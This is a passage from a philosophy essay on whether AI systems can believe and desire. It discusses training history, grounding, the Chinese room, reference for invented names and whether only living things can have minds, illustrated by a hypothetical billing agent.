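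However, judges can reward only what they take to be true. Cappelen and Dever raise this difficulty with SmartCredit, which learns from old loan records that a programmer, Pat, has labelled "high risk" or "low risk". Their theory adapts Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone attaches a name to a thing and later speakers inherit the connection. For SmartCredit, training makes the connection, so its output is about high risk because it was rewarded for matching labels for high risk. Now suppose Pat wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The network may have learned to detect high risk from slightly faulty records, or to detect people who are either high risk or one of those three. To decide which, we could go by what Pat intended or by what the borrowers with the same label really have in common.

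Three stray errors hardly threaten the natural answer, but shared errors are a more serious problem. If all the judges have the same false belief about tax law, training will strengthen whatever states reproduce that belief, and it is hard to see how this could give those states the function of tracking the actual law.

Perfect labels don't remove all doubt either. A network that learns from photographs of stop signs may respond to a complicated pattern of pixels that the signs in them happen to share. A few bits of coloured tape on a sign, which wouldn't confuse a driver, can then change the network's response. Cappelen and Dever observe that we can call this a mistake only if the network was detecting stop signs, and not flawlessly detecting the pattern. The same problem arose with the frog and small dark things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as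 their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a model's states may turn out to be partly or wholly alien to us.

Training on results does not depend on the judges' opinions. Suppose the billing agent's developers gave it thousands of broken programs and rewarded repairs that worked. Its states would then be strengthened because the programs ran properly, rather than because somebody liked its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about robots. Training a model on whether a robot's actions succeed can tie the model's states to the objects the robot handles, but attaching an unchanged language model to a robot body adds nothing.

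The agent may never have seen this company's exchange-rate table during training, in which case none of its states could have acquired the specific function of tracking it. But people also have new thoughts, which a historical theorist can explain as combinations of elements that already have content. The same explanation can apply to the agent if its states combine in a similar way.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that so much should depend on this later training. He calls it "a relatively marginal procedure", since pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote this passage and reply that a system needn't be impressive for its states to be about something, since even very simple animals can have states with content. The reply is fair, but some of the oddity remains. A state that tracks Polish cities could pass through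 the later training almost unchanged, yet become about Poland only at the end. A defender of their view would have to say that the training gave the state a function by preserving it, which is plausible only if changing the state would have made the model's answers worse.

A model's words might also mean something even if its internal states do not. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the two by imagining someone who has beliefs and desires but pronounces French sentences without knowing French. Whether her sentences mean anything is a different question from whether she has a mind. A language model might be the reverse case. We can talk about Aristotle only because others passed on his name, and a model's training connects it to the same practice. On Millikan's account of language, words persist because they serve speakers and hearers, and a new use can inherit its function from earlier ones.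 The billing agent's note could therefore be a meaningful English sentence about exchange rates. This would explain why the staff can rely on it, but it wouldn't show that the agent believed what it wrote.

### Whose functions are they?

A reader's comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raises a more general objection with the example of a PID controller, a simple device that keeps a quantity such as temperature close to a target. Engineers choose its settings because they guide the device successfully, and choose a network's training method for the same reason. In both cases people judge what counts as success. If the controller's purposes are only its makers', it seems the network's are too.

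Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between depending on people for one's history and depending on them for interpretation. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, and their preferences help to explain why the dogs are quick to notice a straying sheep, but a dog can notice one without a shepherd interpreting its brain. A critic can answer that dogs already had minds before anyone bred them, whereas a network starts with random weights. Even so, engineers don't decide which internal states the network will use to perform its task. Gradient descent produces those states, often without anyone knowing what they are, so it would be strange to say that they have their particular functions because somebody intended them to. Dennett makes a similar point with a robot that carries its sleeping owner into the future and makes plans its designer never foresaw.

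A historical theorist can accept that the controller's states have some very simple content, but that content doesn't make them beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model's states to nerve cells that detect edges without knowing anything about edges, and they say they are not arguing that models have minds. A suitable history could therefore remove one obstacle to saying that the billing agent has beliefs, but the agent would still need the right organisation and capabilities.

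Cappelen and Dever's theory is more exposed to the objection because of how they choose between versions of it. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk borrower a 0.001 probability of being high risk, instead of 0.01. The penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under one common scoring rule, the Brier score, but by half under another, the log-loss score. Training with the log-loss score therefore discourages extreme errors more strongly. If SmartCredit is often badly wrong about bitcoin speculators, its output could be about high risk on one version of the theory, and about being either high risk or a bitcoin speculator on another. Cappelen and Dever recommend whichever version would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, which may depend on how many speculators there are and what the bank plans to do with the results. This may suit the bank, but it makes the content depend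 partly on interpreters, and original intentionality was not supposed to depend on them.

They also consider different sources for a machine's purposes, including its designers' intentions, its own survival, and the goals of people and machine taken together, without choosing between them. The choice matters in one of their examples, a network that learns to detect cancer and then keeps adjusting its categories as new cases arrive. Its new grouping of patients might be medically sounder than our category of cancer, or useless. If the designers' intentions fix the network's function, its outputs are still reports on cancer, and poor ones, but if later learning can change its function, they may be accurate reports on something else.

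### Two identical files

Suppose a company has two files of weights for the billing agent. Training produced one of them. The other came from the random-number generator that sets a new network's starting weights, which by sheer chance gave every weight the same value it has in the trained file. When run in the same program with the same error records, each file produces a note that the exchange-rate table is out of date.

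On Sloman and Young's view, either both agents believe this or neither does. That fits how the staff would treat them, since every prediction about one holds for the other. But the view must still explain why a state is about exchange rates and how it can be wrong, and the frog example showed that this is hard to do without relying on the past.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar pair and reach the opposite verdict. When the chance file is created, it has no informational connection to the world, and no selection has given its states a function. Its outputs can be correct or incorrect only by standards that other people bring to them. Once it starts to receive the company's records, it presumably begins to carry information about them, but it still lacks the history. This view has an awkward consequence if a technician accidentally deletes the trained file. If he restores it from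 a backup, the agent presumably keeps its beliefs, because copying passes on a history, much as reproduction does. (Cappelen and Dever leave open a case of this kind, in which someone trains a network on photographs of ducks in Oslo and emails it to Austin.) If he uses the chance file by mistake, the agent loses any beliefs it had, even though the two files are identical.

If functions come from people's purposes, the chance file gets one as soon as the company picks it to repair bills, just as the coin tester got one from the drinks franchise in Panama. This theory avoids the strange result about the backup, but it makes the file's function depend on the company and assigns no function to any particular state inside the network.

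The structural theory has two versions, one that requires a history and one that doesn't. The trained file and the chance file produce the same internal map of countries and capitals and use it in the same way. If exploiting a map requires only that it guide the system to answers we would call correct, both files represent the places on it, but we have chosen the standard of correctness. If the standard has to come from training, as on Williams's account, only the trained file represents those places. We then have to deny that the map explains any of the chance file's success, even though it explains the same answers in both files.

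Coelho Mollo and Millière add a third case, a file that had only pretraining but ended up, by luck, with the same weights as a fully trained one. Its states would have whatever content pretraining can supply, but not the content that comes from learning human preferences. They also think the chance file could begin to acquire content quickly, with even brief further training. But that training would give functions only to the states it affected. After a night of practice on faulty invoices, the agent might have states about invoices and none about Poland, and its answers would not reveal the difference.

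## Whether a mind must be connected to a physical world

Theories based on selection or training explain what a state is about by how it came to exist. According to the embedding condition, the system's causal connections to the world also matter, but people who accept this condition often have very different connections in mind.

Some people who say a mind must be connected to a physical world mean that it needs a body. Living bodies have needs, but whether a thing without needs could want anything is a separate question. Others mean that a mind needs sensors and effectors, which even a thermostat has. The weakest version of the claim requires only a causal link to the world. The billing agent has one, since a failing program causes the error records it receives, and its replies can change a table. A network running in a sealed box, with no input or output, would lack even this. People can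 also have one kind of connection without another. A completely paralysed person has a body but can't move it, and a palaeontologist thinks about dinosaurs that she will never see or touch. So an argument that a mind needs some causal link doesn't show that it needs eyes or hands.

### The Chinese room

The most famous argument against machine understanding begins with a system that has no sensors. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules that tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones that come in. He identifies the characters only by shape. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the characters he hands back answers. The story might be about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and the question might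 be whether he ate it. Searle's answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the story either.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a larger system that includes the rules and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would still not understand Chinese, and he thinks the system couldn't either, because all of it would be inside him.

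That last step is doubtful. Suppose someone asks Searle in Chinese whether the man in the story ate the hamburger, and he correctly writes the characters for "no". If she then asks him in English what the question was, he has no idea. His Chinese answers are consistent with one another but don't reflect his own beliefs, as we would expect if a second set of beliefs were producing them. Searle objects that this argument assumes good answers are enough for understanding, which is the claim he disputes. He is right that good answers don't prove that anything in the example understands Chinese, but his own ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether something else in it does.

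The robot reply is that a computer could have the missing connections if it controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. It could then see hamburgers and pick them up, so its symbols might really be about hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself in a room inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

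Searle seems to be right about the concession, but anyone who accepts the embedding condition can agree with him. The concession refutes only the claim that a suitable program would understand however it was run, which Sloman called extreme and implausible. In the rest of his answer, Searle again infers what the robot understands from what the man inside it understands. If hamburgers reliably trigger one of the robot's symbols, and that symbol leads the robot to pick them up, it is hard to see why the man would have to know this. Nobody expects a nerve cell to know what it is responding to. Searle thinks a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and a camera wouldn't supply those.

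### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer, not just to the people who use it. He compares the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads her to more words she can't read. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually succeed by relying on that language and on her experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thinks learning a first language this way would be impossible.

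Harnad argues that attaching a camera would not solve the problem, because most of the problem is recognising the things that symbols stand for. To recognise a horse, a system first needs something like a copy of the shape the horse casts on the eye. By laying such copies over one another, it can tell how alike two animals look. But the shapes of horses and mules blend into one another, so the system also needs a detector, usually a learned one, for the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. It can then attach the name "horse" to what the detector picks out. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn such detectors.

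Once some words have this kind of basis, we can use them to define others. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn that a zebra is a striped horse and then recognise the first one she sees. Harnad doesn't claim that the copies mean anything by themselves, any more than the image in a camera does. Even named detectors give the system only a list of labels until it can combine the names into statements.

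The dictionary example is a good reason to think that a system can't get all its meanings from definitions, but it doesn't show that the rest must come from sense organs. The billing agent receives its error records as text, yet they give it information about particular events, because they stop arriving when the program stops failing. A printed dictionary can't provide that information, since it stays the same whatever happens.

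### Two programs, one with a camera

In the same 1985 paper, Sloman compares two programs. One controls television cameras and mechanical arms, and exchanges messages with people through a terminal (a screen with a keyboard). The other is the same program without the parts that deal with the cameras and arms, so it has only the terminal. Sloman argues that the second program can think about the same world as the first, like a blind and paralysed person who can still talk and listen. What people tell it links it causally to that world, just as fossils link us causally to prehistory.

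To explain how this is possible, he starts with geometry. The axioms of Euclidean geometry partly define "point", "line" and "intersects" by ruling out interpretations that would make the axioms false. Similarly, someone blind from birth can understand much of what colour words mean, because those words are richly connected to others she shares with sighted people, such as "surface", "edge" and "stripe". A system's concepts as a whole could get much of their meaning this way, with only scattered points of contact with the world.

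Such connections don't fully determine what a thought is about. In the projective geometry of the plane, for example, every theorem remains true if "point" and "line" are swapped. Sloman accepts that thoughts about particular things, such as the Tower of London, or about physical properties found in our world, such as magnetism, need some causal link to this world. Without one, a thinker could suppose that there is *some* old fortress beside *some* river, but couldn't think about the one in London. Causal links narrow down what a thought is about, though he doesn't think they ever remove all ambiguity.

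Sloman's comparison may be less favourable to language models than it looks. His second program has inherited an organisation designed to work with cameras and arms, and he says its symbols and procedures must be rich enough to support seeing and acting. A model trained only on text would have to acquire such an organisation from the text, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Some thoughts may need no link to a physical environment. In 1994 Sloman gave the example of a mind occupied only with number theory. It could believe that there are infinitely many primes, and want to know whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A camera wouldn't connect it to numbers, since numbers don't reflect light or have any other effects. A computer can count its own operations, so it has something to count without objects around it, even if people first learn about numbers by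 counting such objects. In the 1985 paper, Sloman says that the way a computer does this is close to the core of a young child's understanding of number words.

He also points out that a computer's symbols are causally connected to places in its own memory, because an instruction containing an address makes the machine do something to that place. Even a computer with no outside connections therefore has symbols connected to some particular things. Memory locations are a very limited subject matter, but together with the example of number theory they count against a general rule that every belief or desire needs a connection to the outside world, though the rule is much more plausible for beliefs about exchange rates.

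### The same thought in two places

If thoughts about particular things need a causal link to those things, two systems that are exactly alike might think about different things because they are in different places. Philosophers call content that depends on a thinker's surroundings wide content. The standard example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both say the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each group has been talking about the liquid on its own planet.

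The example is slightly awkward for people, whose bodies contain a lot of water, but not for software. Suppose companies in Oslo and Lima run identical copies of the billing agent, and by coincidence both copies receive the same records and messages. Each writes that the table of exchange rates is out of date. If someone in Lima has just updated the table there and no record of this has reached the agent, the note in Lima is false while the note in Oslo is true. The agents' desires would differ in the same way, since correct bills in Lima would not satisfy a desire for correct bills in Oslo.

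Like Dennett's boilers, the two agents are a problem for the claim that systems with the same capabilities have the same beliefs and desires. A defender of this claim could define capabilities more broadly and say that only one of the agents can repair the table in Oslo. But then an agent's capabilities would depend on which company's computers it was connected to, not just on its design.

A better response is to give up the claim that capabilities determine everything about a belief. The two agents still share something, since each represents the table its records come from as out of date. Philosophers call this shared part narrow content. If the company in Oslo moved its agent to Lima, the agent would begin to have beliefs about different bills, but nobody would say that it had only then begun to have beliefs. So wide content shows that surroundings help to determine *what* a system believes,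 but not that they determine *whether* it believes anything.

A harder case is a simulated company, where the error records come from a test and developers have invented the company, its customers and its supplier of exchange rates. The file containing the table may still be real, and the agent's belief about it could be true. Its belief about the supplier would be about nobody, like a child's belief that Father Christmas is coming, but we don't usually conclude that the child has no beliefs. The comparison is imperfect because most of the child's other beliefs are about real things, though the agent's records also come from a real computer and from the real people who wrote them.

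### Inheriting what a word refers to

A language model's words might be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, ants that happen to form the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand have said nothing, but a student who sends it as a text message has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

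Luke might have read that false sentence in a short article and know nothing else about Peano. The only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his message is still about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can also still use the word "elm" to refer to elms. If reference is this easy, a model's lack of experience with apples or mathematicians may not matter, because it learned its words from text in which they already referred to things.

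Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, which might require something like an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words do refer. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write fluently about Peano, most of us would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example supports the view that language can provide the necessary link to the world, though a critic may think Izzy can refer only because he has a human brain.

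Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that the account suits names and words such as "water" better than "democracy", whose history doesn't begin with an object. They also ask what "here" could refer to when a language model produces it, since the model doesn't seem to be anywhere. There is no good answer for a model that only continues text. The billing agent's use of "this folder" is somewhat easier to explain, because the phrase can refer to the folder in which the agent's commands take effect.

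### A name that nobody had used

Inheritance can't fully explain how a model's words refer to things if the model invents a name. Suppose the billing agent discovers an undocumented program that overwrites the exchange-rate table with old figures every night. The agent names the program "Magpie" in its notes. Three hours later it reads the notes, switches the program off, and tells the accounts department that Magpie caused the errors.

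The word "magpie" has a long history, but as a name for a bird. If the agent's use of "Magpie" refers to the program, then people in accounts can inherit that reference when they repeat the name, just as Luke did with "Peano". This doesn't explain how the agent's first use referred to the program. Perhaps the agent fixed the reference with a description made of inherited words, "the program that overwrites the table every night". But on the usual view, a description fixes a name's reference only if someone intends it to.

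In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's history isn't enough to fix what it refers to, even in ordinary cases. He calls the view that history alone fixes reference "naïve externalism", while acknowledging that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse it. H₂O has been involved throughout the history of the word "water", but so has oxygen, because every sample of water contains it. So the history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. The same problem arises with "Magpie". The causes of the agent's introducing the name included the program, the schedule that starts the program and the disk that stores it, so something besides this history has to determine which of them the name refers to.

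Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, held that reference depends partly on a speaker's intention. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a language model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that models have them.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, treat invented names as evidence that language models have beliefs and desires. They first defend the rival idea that a language model only passes on meaning, as a photocopier does. A copied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even if the wind blew the original into the machine. They think this idea can also explain how new sentences have meaning, provided the model is sensitive to whether its training text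 makes sense, so that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

New names are harder to explain on the photocopier view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but its reference can't have come from the training text if nobody there used the name for him.

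Lederman and Mahowald consider several ways people might still supply the reference, but none works well for "Magpie". The agent's developers had never heard of the program, so they could have had only a very general intention that its words mean something. The employee who assigned the task asked for correct bills and knew nothing about the cause of the errors. A later reader could decide what the name refers to, but Lederman and Mahowald object that a reader can also find a sentence in marks left by the wind. The agent had also used the name to switch off the right program before anyone else read it.

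It would be simpler to say that the agent intended "Magpie" to refer to that program. On views like Dennett's, which Lederman and Mahowald call interpretationism, the agent had that intention if attributing it explains the agent's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald regard invented names as some evidence, but not proof, of beliefs, desires and intentions.

A name alone is weak evidence of an intention, however. An operating system gives each running program a number and later uses it to stop the right one, and we can explain this by the numbering scheme its engineers set up, without crediting the system with intentions. Nobody set up "Magpie" in advance, but what the agent could do with the name matters more. If the agent could explain the name, correct a clerk who used it for the wrong program, and drop it on learning the program's official title, an intention would explain a varied set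 of actions. If it could only repeat the name and look it up, it would be more like the operating system.

### Whether words need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also think that "Magpie" needs an intention behind it, but they deny that a language model could have one. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and naturally hears her remark as true, but what she said seems false, because she was talking about an animal. They think the same holds for all language, since any string of sounds or marks could have countless meanings.

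The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit. A speaker doesn't have to think about the conventions of English, but an inner concept has to explain her use of a word. They argue that a language model has no such concepts, because it breaks text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, represents "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat is involved, and learns only to predict more tokens. On their view, "Magpie" means nothing when the agent writes it. Readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they can still learn something useful from it.

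Their argument about "bat" is mistaken as it stands. The word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, but the network then changes those numbers according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research finding that in BERT, an earlier language model, the resulting lists for different senses of a word can form separate clusters. This shows that the network can represent the two uses differently, though not that the lists are concepts.

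In another of their arguments, a community speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They say that a model trained on this community's texts could have exactly the same weights as one trained on ours, and conclude that the model can't be sensitive to meaning. But people write about what happens around them, so if "kettle" meant cat, there would be stories about kettles climbing trees. For the texts to match ours, the community's world would have to differ from ours in a corresponding way, as Twin Earth does. People on Earth and Twin Earth can be alike inside and mean different things by "water", but the word still has a meaning for each of them.

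The requirement that an inner concept explain how a speaker uses a word is more useful than these arguments against models. "Magpie" would meet it if a single state representing the program explained why the agent introduced the name, switched the program off and later blamed it for the errors. Investigators could look for such a state by changing parts of the network. If they found one, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need another reason to deny that the agent meant the program.

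### Systems that see and steer

Many AI systems in 2026 take in images, run software tools and steer vehicles, so the complaint that a machine has access only to words no longer applies to machines in general. Networks that learn to recognise things in images also provide much of what Harnad asked for. Davidson's demand that a speaker and an interpreter respond to shared objects is easier to meet when a person and a system can examine the same photograph.

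Acting on the world also makes a difference. When a self-driving car slows for a cyclist, it changes what its cameras pick up next, which affects what it does after that. Sloman argues that such loops help give a system's internal structures their content, because the loops would work in only some possible environments. If an internal state helped a car avoid cyclists on thousands of different streets, it would be hard to interpret that state as being about anything other than cyclists.

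Searle would not be persuaded, since images also reach the network as numbers, which he would regard as more symbols for the man in the room. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly argue that the same kind of network can learn from text, images or protein sequences, and that nothing in its numbers indicates which of these they represent. But nothing in a nerve impulse from the eye marks it as visual either. It is a visual signal because of how it is connected to the eye and the rest of the brain, and a defender of machines can say the same about a car's numbers and their connection to its cameras.

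Adding a camera doesn't guarantee that a system's states are about what the camera shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions on information and selection can be met without a body, and having a body doesn't guarantee that they are met. A body doesn't guarantee that a system meets the historical condition either, because a car whose software came from a freak accident could have the same cameras and wheels as any other. Adding sensors also doesn't answer the objection that a machine has no needs of its own, and so nothing to gain or lose from what it detects.

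## Whether only living things can believe and desire

The billing agent gains nothing from correct bills and loses nothing if the company fails. It isn't alive, so it doesn't have to do anything to stay alive. Some philosophers think that not being alive is enough to prevent it from believing or wanting anything, but their reasons differ greatly. One is that words such as "believe" and "want" apply only to living things. Others are that only living things have anything at stake, that brains have causal powers that computers lack, and that beliefs and desires require consciousness or pleasure, which perhaps only organisms have. Some of these reasons count much more strongly against desire than against belief.

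### Flies and clockwork beetles

Wittgenstein remarked that it is hard to see how anyone could even think of a stone as having sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes when we look at a wriggling fly. Long (2010), in *Why Life Is Necessary for Mind*, argues that we think the fly is trying to get free because we know that flies look for food and avoid capture. Realistic movement alone isn't enough. If someone built a toy beetle that ran on a watch battery and crawled across a table very realistically, we wouldn't think it was trying to get anywhere once we knew what it was.

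Long concludes that psychological words apply literally only to living things. His argument has roughly three premises.

1. We are justified in ascribing mental states to something only if its behaviour expresses them, as a wince expresses pain.
2. Behaviour expresses mental states only if it arises from the thing's own needs, interests and concerns.
3. A machine that isn't alive has no needs, interests or concerns of its own, only those of the people who designed it.

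Long counts something as living if it has enough of the features that biology textbooks list, such as cells, nutrition, growth and reproduction. He leaves open whether life must be based on carbon, and he doesn't require a natural birth. On his view, if scientists made human sperm and eggs from chemicals and grew a baby in an artificial womb, the baby would have a mind. But if visitors from another planet turned out to be nonliving devices, he thinks we would have to take back whatever we had said about their thoughts.

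Long's main opponent, William Lycan, describes an android called Harry who behaves in every situation just as a talented American adult might. Lycan thinks we have the same evidence about Harry's mind as about one another's. Long replies that an actor can display grief without feeling any, and that Harry's behaviour could be a similar display. But we know the actor isn't grieving because of other things she does, such as laughing with her friends after the play, whereas nothing Harry does would show that he is only acting.

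Lycan's most difficult case for Long is Henrietta. A virus is attacking her nervous system, so surgeons replace her nerve cells with tiny devices that do the same work, until none of the originals are left. Her intelligence, personality and talent for poetry don't change. Long is willing to say that she still has a mind if her body is mostly alive, even though her brain is now electronic. But he thinks that if the surgeons also replaced the rest of her body, what she said about her needs and feelings would become "explanatorily irrelevant".

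This is plausible for hunger, but not for everything else Henrietta wants. Suppose that before the last operation she promises to visit her sister on Sunday, and on Sunday she goes. Her friends would say that she wanted to see her sister and believed she would be at home. Long could answer that the electronic devices now explain the visit. But they already controlled her movements while her body was alive, and he accepted that she had beliefs and desires then, so it is hard to see why replacing her liver should make the difference.

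Long's conclusion covers every mental state, but his examples are mostly of pain, fear, fatigue and affection. His second premise is less convincing for beliefs, because people believe many things that have little to do with their needs, such as that Saturn has rings.

### What people say about robots and chatbots

Long takes his thesis from Paul Ziff, who argued in 1959 that "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction because only living things can feel tired. If this is a rule of ordinary language, what ordinary speakers say is evidence for or against it. Brian McLaughlin, who studied with both Ziff and Long, helped collect some of this evidence in two experiments.

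McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, told participants about an imaginary company that makes robots out of silicon and steel. Nobody can tell these robots from newborn babies, koalas, praying mantises or Venus flytraps by their looks or behaviour. The robot baby cries when pinched and needs its nappy changed. In one question, a bee stings both Jane, a real baby, and Jane-R, her robot double. Participants rated the statement "Jane-R feels a sensation of pain" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), then rated the same statement about Jane. Other questions were about itches, warmth and pressure.

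The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of the 81 who understood the story. They were far more willing to ascribe sensations to the living things than to the robots. Whether something was a robot or an organism accounted for about 76% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Participants were more willing to ascribe feelings even to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby. In the second experiment, which kept 170 of 200 participants, the researchers added a short test of whether people think past an obvious but wrong answer. Those who passed tended to be less willing to ascribe feelings to the robots, so this reluctance doesn't seem to be just a hasty reaction.

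The results fit Long's view, but they don't show that life was what mattered to the participants. The robots also differed from the organisms in what they were made of and in having a manufacturer. Participants judged each robot alongside its living double, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast.

More importantly, all the questions were about sensations. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that knowing what a robot is made of may stop people from ascribing pain to it, but not from ascribing beliefs, preferences or intentions. They also discuss an experiment by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery in which most people said a robot called Jimmy saw red, but were reluctant to say it felt pain. McLaughlin and Rose reject the idea that thinking requires life by definition. They compare thinking to flying, which animals did long before aeroplanes did.

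People's first reactions can differ from their considered judgements. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a screen, and viewers readily describe what the shapes are trying to do. In *You, Robot*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014) use a new experiment on robots to argue that two kinds of mental process produce such judgements, as they do when we think about other people's minds. One is fast and automatic, and cues such as eyes or lifelike movement can trigger it. The other is slower and more reflective. Someone might therefore see a robot vacuum cleaner as wanting to get past her chair, and then deny on reflection that it wants anything.

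Surveys about chatbots seem to support the opposite conclusion from the experiments with robot babies. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, reports that in recent surveys most participants said ChatGPT was conscious. They presumably know that ChatGPT isn't alive, so if they meant what they said, they don't take "conscious" to exclude nonliving things by definition, as "bachelor" excludes husbands.

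But the survey respondents may not have meant what they said. Peters lists ten attitudes that could produce the same answer. Someone who says that a chatbot is conscious might be giving the answer she thinks the researchers expect, showing loyalty to an online community, or playing along as she would with a cartoon character. She might also accept the claim as a working assumption without thinking it true, as engineers do with Newtonian mechanics. The owners of Replika, a companion chatbot, market it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. The surveys relied on self-reports, so they can't easily distinguish these attitudes from belief.

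Sincerely attributing a belief to a robot seems to be the same as believing that the robot has it, though some researchers say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without any view about whether the states are real. Someone who says that a robot "wants" to reach its charger, but doesn't believe that it wants anything, is either pretending or using shorthand for how the robot works. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask what else the speaker infers from the remark and whether they would take it back under questioning.

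People's answers also depend on how someone describes the machine. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing language models as companions changed people's answers to a survey about 40 mental capacities. Such surveys typically include having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a platform for studying this effect in robots. A simulated robot drives to a shelf in a bookshop, and a language model describes the trip in terms of beliefs and intentions, of purposes, or of mechanisms. The robot behaves the same way in all three cases, so if people ascribed beliefs to it only after the first kind of description, they would be responding to the words.

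Surveys like these can show whether speakers treat "the machine believes it" as a contradiction and what makes them more or less willing to say it, but not whether the machine believes anything, just as a survey about whales couldn't show whether whales are fish. They are most useful against Ziff, because a supposed rule of ordinary language is unlikely to be a real rule if most ordinary speakers ignore it.

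Long allows that living with androids might lead people to extend their concept of mind. But he prefers to say that we would be using words for mental states in a secondary sense, as children do when they say that a doll is in pain. It is appropriate to pretend to give the doll an aspirin, but not to really give it one. By this test, talk about the billing agent isn't like talk about a doll. If the staff say that the agent believes the wrong company supplies the exchange rates, the appropriate response is to really send it the right name, and they do.

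### Having something at stake

One version of the argument appeals to needs without making any claim about the meanings of words. On this version, something can want things only if its life can go well or badly, which is possible only if it has to keep itself alive. Food matters to a bird because it will die if it doesn't eat, but a computer doesn't have to do anything to go on existing, so nothing matters to it and it wants nothing.

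Jay Rosenberg, who thought that rational machines were possible, made a similar complaint about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. A human therapist chooses her words to help her client, whereas ELIZA has no aims and can't care what happens to anyone. Rosenberg thought later machines might have interests of their own, but Long doubts it. Engineers could build a robot that recharged itself, oiled its own joints and became aggressive if anyone interfered, but he thinks that the engineers, not the robot, would care whether it ran smoothly. He asks whether the robot would care about the difference between being torn apart by a dog and being carefully dismantled by a technician for cleaning.

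Needs and desires don't match as closely as this argument requires. A lawn is alive and will die without water, but Searle uses "my lawn is thirsty" as his example of a desire we ascribe only figuratively. So something can have a stake in what happens without wanting anything. People also want many things that do nothing to keep them alive, such as a victory for their team or happiness for their grandchildren after they are dead. A hunger striker wants something else more than the food she needs. A defender of the argument could say that such desires grow out of simpler ones for food and safety. That may be true of animals, but the defender would still have to show that desires can't arise in any other way.

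Sloman replies that desires need mechanisms that generate and compare goals. This explains why we literally say that a thirsty dog wants water but not that a lawn does. The dog can form the goal of drinking and weigh it against staying near its owner. Dogs evolved such mechanisms because they aided survival, but a similar mechanism in a machine could serve other ends. Suppose the billing agent notices, while repairing the program, that the company has charged a customer twice. If it forms the goal of reporting this, judges that more urgent than the exchange rates, and returns to the rates afterwards, it is generating and comparing goals. It isn't doing so if it only works through a list of jobs that an employee wrote.

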